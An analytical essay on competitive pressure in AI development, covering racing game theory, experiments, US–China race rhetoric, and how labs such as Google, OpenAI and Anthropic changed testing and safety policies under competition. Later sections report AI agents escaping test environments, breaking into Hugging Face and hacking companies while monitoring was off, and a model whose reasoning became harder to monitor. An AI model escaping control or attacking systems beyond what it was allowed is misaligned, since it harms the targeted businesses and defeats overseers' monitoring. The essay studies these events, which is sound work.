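Several of Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations "deploy untrustworthy AI systems". It also gave three reasons for building large models itself: some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

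Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The company had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. That fits the calculation of whether to release a system or keep testing it, because holding a system back protects the public less when others have released something similar.

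Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) called the company's strategy "a calculated bet". "If powerful AI is coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. In 2015, Altman had also started from the premise that powerful AI was coming regardless. In September 2026, Amodei applied the same reasoning to authoritarian states.

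Whether the bet is good depends partly on how much the new competitor makes everyone hurry. Suppose a careless lab has no competitors and its system would be 60% safe. A careful lab, whose system would be 90% safe, joins and wins half the time, which raises the average to 75%. If the competition then makes both labs cut their safety by 15 points, the average falls back to 60%, the same as if the careful lab had stayed out. If they cut more than that, the average is lower than if it had stayed out.

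A founder can easily misjudge the effect of starting another AI company, because it is much easier to imagine what a careless rival would do alone than to see how a new competitor would change that rival's plans. Each new company that acts on the belief that AI is coming regardless also makes that belief more accurate.

### Racing now to be careful later

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument about countries in June 2024, writing that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race to AGI. Someone who believes that has an enmity close to 1, and in the example would release once the chance of a rival going first passed about 11%. That belief also explains why he thought governments would fear a delay of only a few months.

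He wanted the United States to extend its lead and then use part of it to work on safety. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote, in a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a longer lead lowers r, and a country that can lower r from 30% to 5% can keep testing even at an enmity of 1.

But the plan works only if the leader slows down once it is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that it would, because the current Trump administration has announced that it wants AI dominance and has shown little concern for alignment. The plan also assumes that the rival won't speed up in response. If it does, r may end up no lower than before, with both countries further along and neither having done the extra testing.

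### How talk of a race can start one

A lab or government that talks about winning a race gives its rivals evidence that it is racing. Suppose lab A has an enmity of 0.5 and thinks there is a 15% chance that lab B will release first. That is below the 20% limit, so A keeps testing. Then B's chief executive says publicly that B must win the race. A thinks a lab about to release is twice as likely to say this as a lab that isn't, so it raises its estimate to about 26% and releases at once. B's engineers, who may have been planning another year of tests, now have proof that A was racing.

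B's statement was weak evidence, and A interpreted it reasonably. It changed A's decision because A was already close to the point where it would stop testing. A lab with lower enmity would have kept testing, so whether such a statement is dangerous can depend on how much the rivals trust each other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the call for countries to race could become self-fulfilling. A country that races may convince its opponent that the opponent must race too or be dominated. It may also lead the opponent to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible.

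American leaders have treated AI as a race with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 Axios report that officials in the Biden administration had privately weighed every move and risk with the aim of keeping China from getting there first. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). China was promoting cooperation at the time and rejected the idea of a contest. A Chinese official who reads the American statements has reason to doubt that the United States would keep to a mutual slowdown.

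In the late 1950s, the United States feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union. By 1961 it had discovered that it was ahead, but most of its build-up came after that. The mistake therefore can't explain the whole build-up, but a programme that begins in fear can evidently continue after the reason for the fear is gone. AI companies that order data centres years ahead because they overestimate a rival could likewise keep building after they discover their mistake.

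### Whether the race with China is a fiction

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of an AI race creates risks in addition to those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their point and warns that people who think in terms of a race come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them. On this view, even an imaginary race makes precautions less likely and discourages research groups from talking to each other.

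Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke accept that rivalry between the two countries in AI is inevitable for now, but argue that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

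Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke offer several kinds of evidence about China's intentions. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, its leaders have not made AGI a national target, and its main AI policies promote adoption across the economy. They also found no sign of a huge state project to build AGI. However, much of this evidence concerns what officials write and say, and a government racing in secret might say the same things.

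Some of the people who promote the race story benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign threats. The promoters' stake in the race story is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. Some of them probably believe the story, and many previously had much the same fear about Google.

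### The case that the rivalry is real

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He calls both "barely controlled" and thinks their only limits are financial and physical. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

People who take this view don't have to show that China is racing to AGI today. A country that wants AI for its factories and hospitals needs many of the same chips, data centres and engineers as a country that wants to dominate its rivals, and it could change its aims faster than a rival could rebuild a lost lead. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. If American officials wrongly assumed that China would never try to take the lead, they might find out too late to respond.

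How much that possibility should count depends on enmity. At an enmity of 1, being overtaken while waiting would be so bad that a 15% chance of a Chinese breakthrough would justify hurrying, but at 0.25 the same chance would not. Two people can therefore agree about China's intentions and still disagree about whether to race, because they expect different consequences if China won. Those consequences depend largely on whether the first developer would gain a decisive advantage.

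In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what it means to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would become military domination. A government that can't answer those questions has no good basis for choosing a high value of e.

### Checking the beliefs

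Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest some signs that would distinguish a real race between countries from an imagined one. In a real race, governments would invest heavily in the most advanced systems, researchers would stop moving freely between leading labs and countries, and developers would stop publishing the weights of their best models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little of this in 2025. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and noted that the United States had allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

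These signs are more useful for detecting a race than for ruling one out. Developers publish weights for commercial reasons too, and a government could fund a secret project while its companies carried on as before. Unusual purchases of chips and electricity would be harder to hide than a change of policy.

If China started racing to build AGI, the order of events would help show why. Heavy state investment before American leaders declared a race would support the view that China always intended to compete. If the investment came afterwards, and internal documents cited American statements as the reason, it would support the warning that talk of a race was a self-fulfilling prophecy.

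Beliefs about commercial rivals are easier to check, because companies release models every few months. Before each release, a lab could record its estimate of the chance that a competitor would release a comparable system during another month of testing, then compare its estimates with what competitors did. If it had estimated 40% each time but competitors had released within the month only one time in ten, the lab would have been cutting its tests short because it overestimated how likely rivals were to release.

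## Experiments and simulations of racing behaviour

If developers cut testing because they fear being overtaken, people in a similar position should take more risks when a rival does or when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by paying people recruited online to play rival companies in a technology race.

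### A race for two pounds

Participants played in pairs, each choosing between Safe and Unsafe development every round without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units to Safe's 1 against a Safe rival and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

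Only a winner or joint winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The table gives the expected earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, using the average race length of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
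|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

For such players, the race is a deadlock at 10%, because both slightly prefer racing to mutual restraint. At 60% and 90% it is a stag hunt. At 60%, a player should choose Safe only if at least 68% confident that the rival will too. At 90%, 3% confidence is enough, so players should be much more careful.

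Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that participants would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. Their second registered prediction, that people's willingness to gamble would predict their choices, was also wrong.

Participants in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a barely statistically significant difference. One figure caption reverses the direction of the difference. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the others behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

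### Copying the rival

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants tended to follow their opponent. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it too were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.61, p = 0.002). An otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65%.

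The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in a model that included the participant's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) without it. The effect also depended on the participant's previous move (p = 0.011 for the interaction). The combined coefficients imply that participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. Falling behind may therefore encourage risk-taking mainly when both players have just chosen Safe.

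Even the evidence for copying is weaker in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. The opponent's coefficient falls to 0.28 (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs. These patterns are good hypotheses for a new experiment, which should also include people with no rival, because this one cannot show how much competition itself increased risk-taking.

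### A private setback and a shared catastrophe

Participants who were behind earned more in every round by choosing Unsafe, and they faced no setback unless they caught up. Fear of losing may have influenced them, but the payoffs alone could explain their behaviour.

In the experiment, one participant's recklessness could not cause a setback for another, so the results can't be used to test the effect of the hazard externality or Tan's claim that a shared catastrophe deters nobody. People might be more careful if their risks also fell on others, or less careful because they would bear only part of the harm.

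### How unsafe strategies spread

Han had earlier studied races with simulated players in *To regulate or not*, written with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing well rather than work out the best strategy.

A race takes W rounds and ends with a prize B. Each round also brings in market income b, which the players divide according to their speed. Safe play costs c per round. Unsafe play avoids that cost and is s times as fast, but has a probability p of causing a setback that wipes out the player's earnings. If inspectors detect unsafe play, the player earns nothing that round.

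The population has 100 players. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and "conditionally safe" players start with Safe and then copy their rival's previous move. A player earning f₁ copies the strategy of another earning f₂ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

If β (beta) is 0, a player has a 50% chance of copying another player, regardless of what either earns. If β is large, players almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less. Players also occasionally switch strategy at random. The model calculates how common each strategy is in the long run.

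In a short race for a large prize, two thresholds determine the outcome:

1. Two unsafe players finish s times as fast as two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. Universal safety therefore earns the players more if p is above 1 − 1/s.
2. A safe player wins half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one, which is three times as much in total. Allowing for speed and setbacks, safe strategies spread only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

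If unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe play takes over and the players are better off for it. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play takes over even though all the players would earn more if everyone were safe. Above 78%, safe strategies take over. With five players in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who plays unsafely and wins.

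In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and the players can end up too cautious. If b is 4 and c is 1, two safe players earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe players facing a 40% setback risk expect 1.2 each. Yet without inspections, conditionally safe players displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25%. *To regulate or not* concludes that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. This result depends on the odd assumption that a conditionally safe player who copies an unsafe rival bears no setback risk. In an extension where a setback wipes out both players' earnings, 50% is both the risk above which two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones and the risk above which conditionally safe players displace unsafe ones, so the players are no longer too cautious.

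The same extension leaves the short-race thresholds unchanged, since a safe player who has lost the prize has little left at stake. The model includes only the players' earnings. A real catastrophe could destroy far more than a company's earnings from AI, so the model's 33% threshold does not mean that society should accept a 30% risk.

### A player who cheats once

Many participants in the 2026 experiment began with Unsafe and then responded to their rival, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy that does this. The new strategy makes universal safety unstable. Against a player who always chooses Safe, it plays Unsafe once and stays half a step ahead, and as in the 2013 model, this small lead is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, it has a 10% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99 units, compared with 59 from playing Safe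 throughout.

At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be conditionally safe. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe player copies its rival's Unsafe move from the second round, so it stays half a step behind and collects the higher income without risking a setback. Coming second would not protect it from a catastrophe that hit both players.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with strong imitation (β = 2), the model predicts players will choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels. Players in the experiment chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han get a much better fit by lowering β to 0.01 and increasing random switching. At that β, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 units more. The better fit comes largely from assuming that people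 respond weakly to payoffs, so it is not strong evidence that people chose these strategies for their payoffs.

### AI models as players

Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the two-player game. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%, but about half of its games matched none of the 11 common patterns of play, all of which appeared among the human participants. In races with three to five AI players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors.

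A model can also make valid moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models, which may understand the game much better. Even so, the differences between the models make it hard to treat any of them as a substitute for human players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also found systematic differences between models in simulated nuclear crises.

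### Intelligence Rising

Role-play lets people try a much wider range of actions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an early version of what became Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies developing AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, think tanks, university courses and student groups, among others. In at least 10 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance.

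In the games, companies almost always raced when research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves. Espionage was common, and in quite a few games the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI. The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly often broke down because someone cheated.

No team delayed the final deployment over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams paused before reaching AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

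These games are weak evidence about what companies would do, because the rules encourage much of this behaviour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Three of them also ran the games and decided what happened when players tried something the rules did not cover. Players face no real losses when a simulated world ends, which may also affect their choices. The team had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and had no comparison games without a race.

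Many players already knew about AI risks, which makes their refusal to delay more striking. But they were playing executives and presidents, so they may have done what they expected such people to do rather than what they would have done themselves. The games are therefore better evidence of how informed people expect a race to unfold than of how they would act in one.

Policymakers have taken part in other exercises. Girven, writing for RAND's project on the geopolitics of AGI, counts 52 sessions based on nine crisis scenarios, whose players included policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format, in which participants advise on an acute national crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026)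 reports on exercises in three countries, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each. These exercises can show how officials handle a crisis, but they don't measure whether a rival's progress makes officials accept more risk.

### From online players to company boards

The participants in the 2026 experiment were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African. Each decided alone and anonymously, with two minutes per choice. A company board has advisers, legal duties and a reputation to protect, which should make it more careful, but it also has investors who may want it to hurry. The 56% rate of Unsafe play is therefore almost no evidence of how often companies cut corners on safety. The participants' indifference to a higher risk may not apply to companies either, since a company can pay someone to do the calculation.

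The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to carry over to other settings. Fernández Domingos and Han note that similar strategies are common when people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Groups from AI companies played four of the Intelligence Rising games, and none of their teams delayed the final deployment either, which hints that expertise alone doesn't make people wait.

A better test would have executives, officials and an online sample play the same game, including a version in which one player's setback wipes out everyone's earnings. If all three groups copied their rivals to a similar degree, online experiments would be much stronger evidence about how boards and governments behave.

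## What frontier developers have done under competition

The effect of competition is harder to isolate in real companies than in an experiment, where the researcher sets the payoffs and sees every move. The evidence consists of release dates, leaked documents, staff complaints and published policies, which seldom show why a company acted as it did. A developer that cuts its testing from six months to a week may be afraid of a rival, or it may have automated its tests, made only a small change to a system it had already tested, or concluded that the risk is low.

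Some kinds of evidence point to rivalry more clearly than a short test does:

- The company changed its plans soon after a rival's release.
- Internal documents from the time mention rivals.
- The company itself gives competition as its reason.
- The company rewrote its safety policy so that its precautions depend on what rivals do.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that rivalry is rushing a company. If 80% of rushed companies shorten their tests, but so do 60% of other companies, learning that the company shortened its tests should raise the observer's estimate only to 57%. If 40% of rushed companies write a memo citing a rival's launch, but only 4% of other companies do, finding such a memo should raise the estimate from 50% to 91%. A company's public explanation is harder to weigh, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise can blame its rivals.

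### Bing chat and Bard in 2023

Google's launch of its chatbot Bard is the clearest early case, because we can compare the same company before and after a rival's release. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Bloomberg, carried by Insurance Journal, 2023) draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had not yet put consumer-friendly generative AI into its products. Employees said the company had been cautious about the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised.

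In December, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red". That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Products still needed a perfect score in some categories, such as child safety, but she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness.

In February, an employee wrote in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it. In March, members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. People familiar with the matter said she overruled it. Gennai said she added to the list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

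Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine about six weeks before Google released its own. Microsoft staff had raised similar concerns in several documents ten months before Google's reviewers did, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Meta employees had circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products.

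The timing, internal documents and staff accounts all suggest that rivalry lowered Google's standards. But ChatGPT's success also gave Google new information. Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment", and they could have learned that from watching ChatGPT's users even if they hadn't feared losing their own. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, told Bloomberg that the code red had brought positive changes.

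Google relaxed precautions against bias and false or harmful answers. Bard could give someone bad advice about landing a plane, but nobody thought it could cause a catastrophe. The case therefore shows that a rival's launch can lead a company to accept more risk, but not how much risk it would accept if the potential harm were much greater.

### Less time for testers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models. Testers had days to evaluate the new model o3, while GPT-4 had been tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the shorter period "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

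Four days later, OpenAI gave a different explanation for changes in its testing. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that could keep up, and would continue to have experts examine models in depth. If o3 needed less testing because OpenAI had better tools and had already tested related models, comparing days of testing with six months exaggerates how much scrutiny was lost.

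Automated testing works better for known dangers than for new ones. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers found some of GPT-4's dangers only after two months, and a quick set of prepared questions would probably miss such dangers. The eight people who spoke to the Financial Times were well placed to know how long they had for testing, but not necessarily why managers had set those deadlines, so the reports are strong evidence of shorter tests and weaker evidence of the motive.

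In spring 2025, developers sometimes published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, which describes a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, as it had with Bard. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, a similar document, saying that the model was not at the frontier. A missing document doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, but outsiders can't check without it.

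Companies now have less freedom over such documents because the law requires some of them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework to show how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

A developer can document a model's risks thoroughly and still release it quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, is dated 27 days later. OpenAI released the model even though the card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor its written reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

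### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's updated framework also contains a clause for the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but only if it

1. confirms that the risks have really changed,
2. publicly acknowledges the adjustment,
3. judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
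4. keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

The fourth condition matters most for a race because it limits the undercutting that lowers safety in the 2013 model. A company that follows OpenAI's clause may lower its safety towards a careless rival's level but not below it, so two companies that both followed it could not drive each other's safety to zero. They could still end up barely safer than the most careless developer in the industry.

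The clause may also loosen a commitment that was not very strict to begin with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, describes the new framework as better structured than the old one but criticizes it for not specifying how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A company could weaken its precautions under such a policy without invoking the clause.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a similar exception, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and lobby the US government for regulation. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind likewise warns that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others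 adopt them.

Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". That is plausible for misuse, because someone who can already get help with a weapon from one unprotected model gains little from a second. It is much less plausible for accidents. If each of two unprotected systems had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, adding the second would raise the total risk from 5% to 9.75%. The second would add nothing only if both systems would fail in the same circumstances, as in Polborn's model.

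### Anthropic's revised promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't provide a required safeguard or an adequate temporary substitute, it would withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training, depending on which safeguard was missing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with two lists. One contains what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix sets out when the company will still delay for safety. The table compares the two policies for a dangerous model whose safeguards are not ready.

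| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause or withdraw the model | Delay while the lead is significant |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause or withdraw the model | Delay until its own safeguards are as good |
| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | May lower its requirements | Keep to its own plans, with no promise to delay |

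The new promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace uses a different baseline, but it suggests that the promises could soon apply. Even then, the first promise would help only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. Such evidence is hard to imagine while the lead changes every few weeks.

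Anthropic's main reason for loosening its promise is close to the racing argument. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, before competition had forced it to.

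In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and by the time slower laboratory trials had finished, stronger models were available.
- The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and government action on AI safety had been slow.
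- It might be impossible for one company to meet the highest requirements. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

The last reason also involves competition, though less obviously. Under the old policy, a company that could not meet a requirement would have had to stop, and a company loses far less by stopping when no rival can overtake it. Without competitors, it could have kept the promise and waited for better security.

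The research organisation GovAI confirms in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing. This is therefore the best-documented case of a company making a written promise to stop, then removing it and citing other developers as the reason. The change does not show that Anthropic released anything less safely. The company points out that its earlier policy led it to build stronger filters against weapons misuse, which it has kept, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Competition seems to have helped spread these policies as well as weaken them.

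Anthropic made another policy change in May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter security standard. It narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, explaining that the dangers in question did not call for it. Readers cannot tell from the published text whether this was an honest correction or a way to make the standard easier to meet in time for a release.

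### Developers that held back

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down twice. It first responded to the Hugging Face break-in by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. OpenAI then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra would reach the company's "Critical" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

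OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Separately, it kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Some accounts describe this less precisely, as pausing a large training run. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, it disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training again.

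OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The breach very likely played some part, though, and it gave OpenAI selfish reasons for caution, since a company whose agents attack other businesses can expect lawsuits and lost customers. As in the two-lab example, even a purely selfish lab waits once the danger to itself is large enough. OpenAI's pause could reflect the same self-interest, so it does not show that the company would give up as much to prevent harm that fell only on others.

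The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper was right, a reorganisation is weak evidence of pressure from rivals.

When OpenAI did release Astra, it did so in stages. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that only a limited group of testers could use its full hacking abilities. Most of the racing models let a developer choose only between releasing a system and holding it back, or between more and less safety at a fixed trade-off. A staged release lets a company sell nearly all of a model while withholding the most dangerous part, so it gets more safety for each sale it gives up. Staging offers less protection against dangers that come from the model itself during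 training or internal use.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. The company planned to publish the model's weights, so it had to act before the release, because a developer can't add filters or cut off an abuser once people can download the model.

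With a score of 81%, the model is still a much more capable hacker than its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank but notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures before it published the weights. Moonshot may also have given up little, since most customers want a model to write software, not attack it. Even so, it lowered the score when it was months behind the leaders and had no obvious need to publicise a lower one.

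### Safeguards that customers never see

Customers and regulators mostly see the models that companies release. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, the GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned about the models that companies use internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that these models have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but he did not name any.

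OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

A developer has good reason to switch off some safeguards when testing the limits of what a model can do, because it learns little about a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which does not stop the model from acting. OpenAI admitted in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

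OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. With a fixed supply of chips, that means about 17% less research using those models, which is enough to matter in a close race. Neither company has said that it left monitoring out to keep up with rivals. Underestimating the danger would explain the omission just as well, since the models escaped in ways their developers had not expected.

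Internal safeguards are nonetheless where the racing argument predicts the largest cuts, because neither customers nor rivals can easily check them.

### How the record compares with the models

The racing models predict that a developer will take fewer precautions when a rival gets closer. Google's change of course in December 2022 fits this prediction well, as does Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead. The promise to delay resembles the 2013 model's result that a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic's promise to match rivals with strong safeguards is what a player in a stag hunt would offer.

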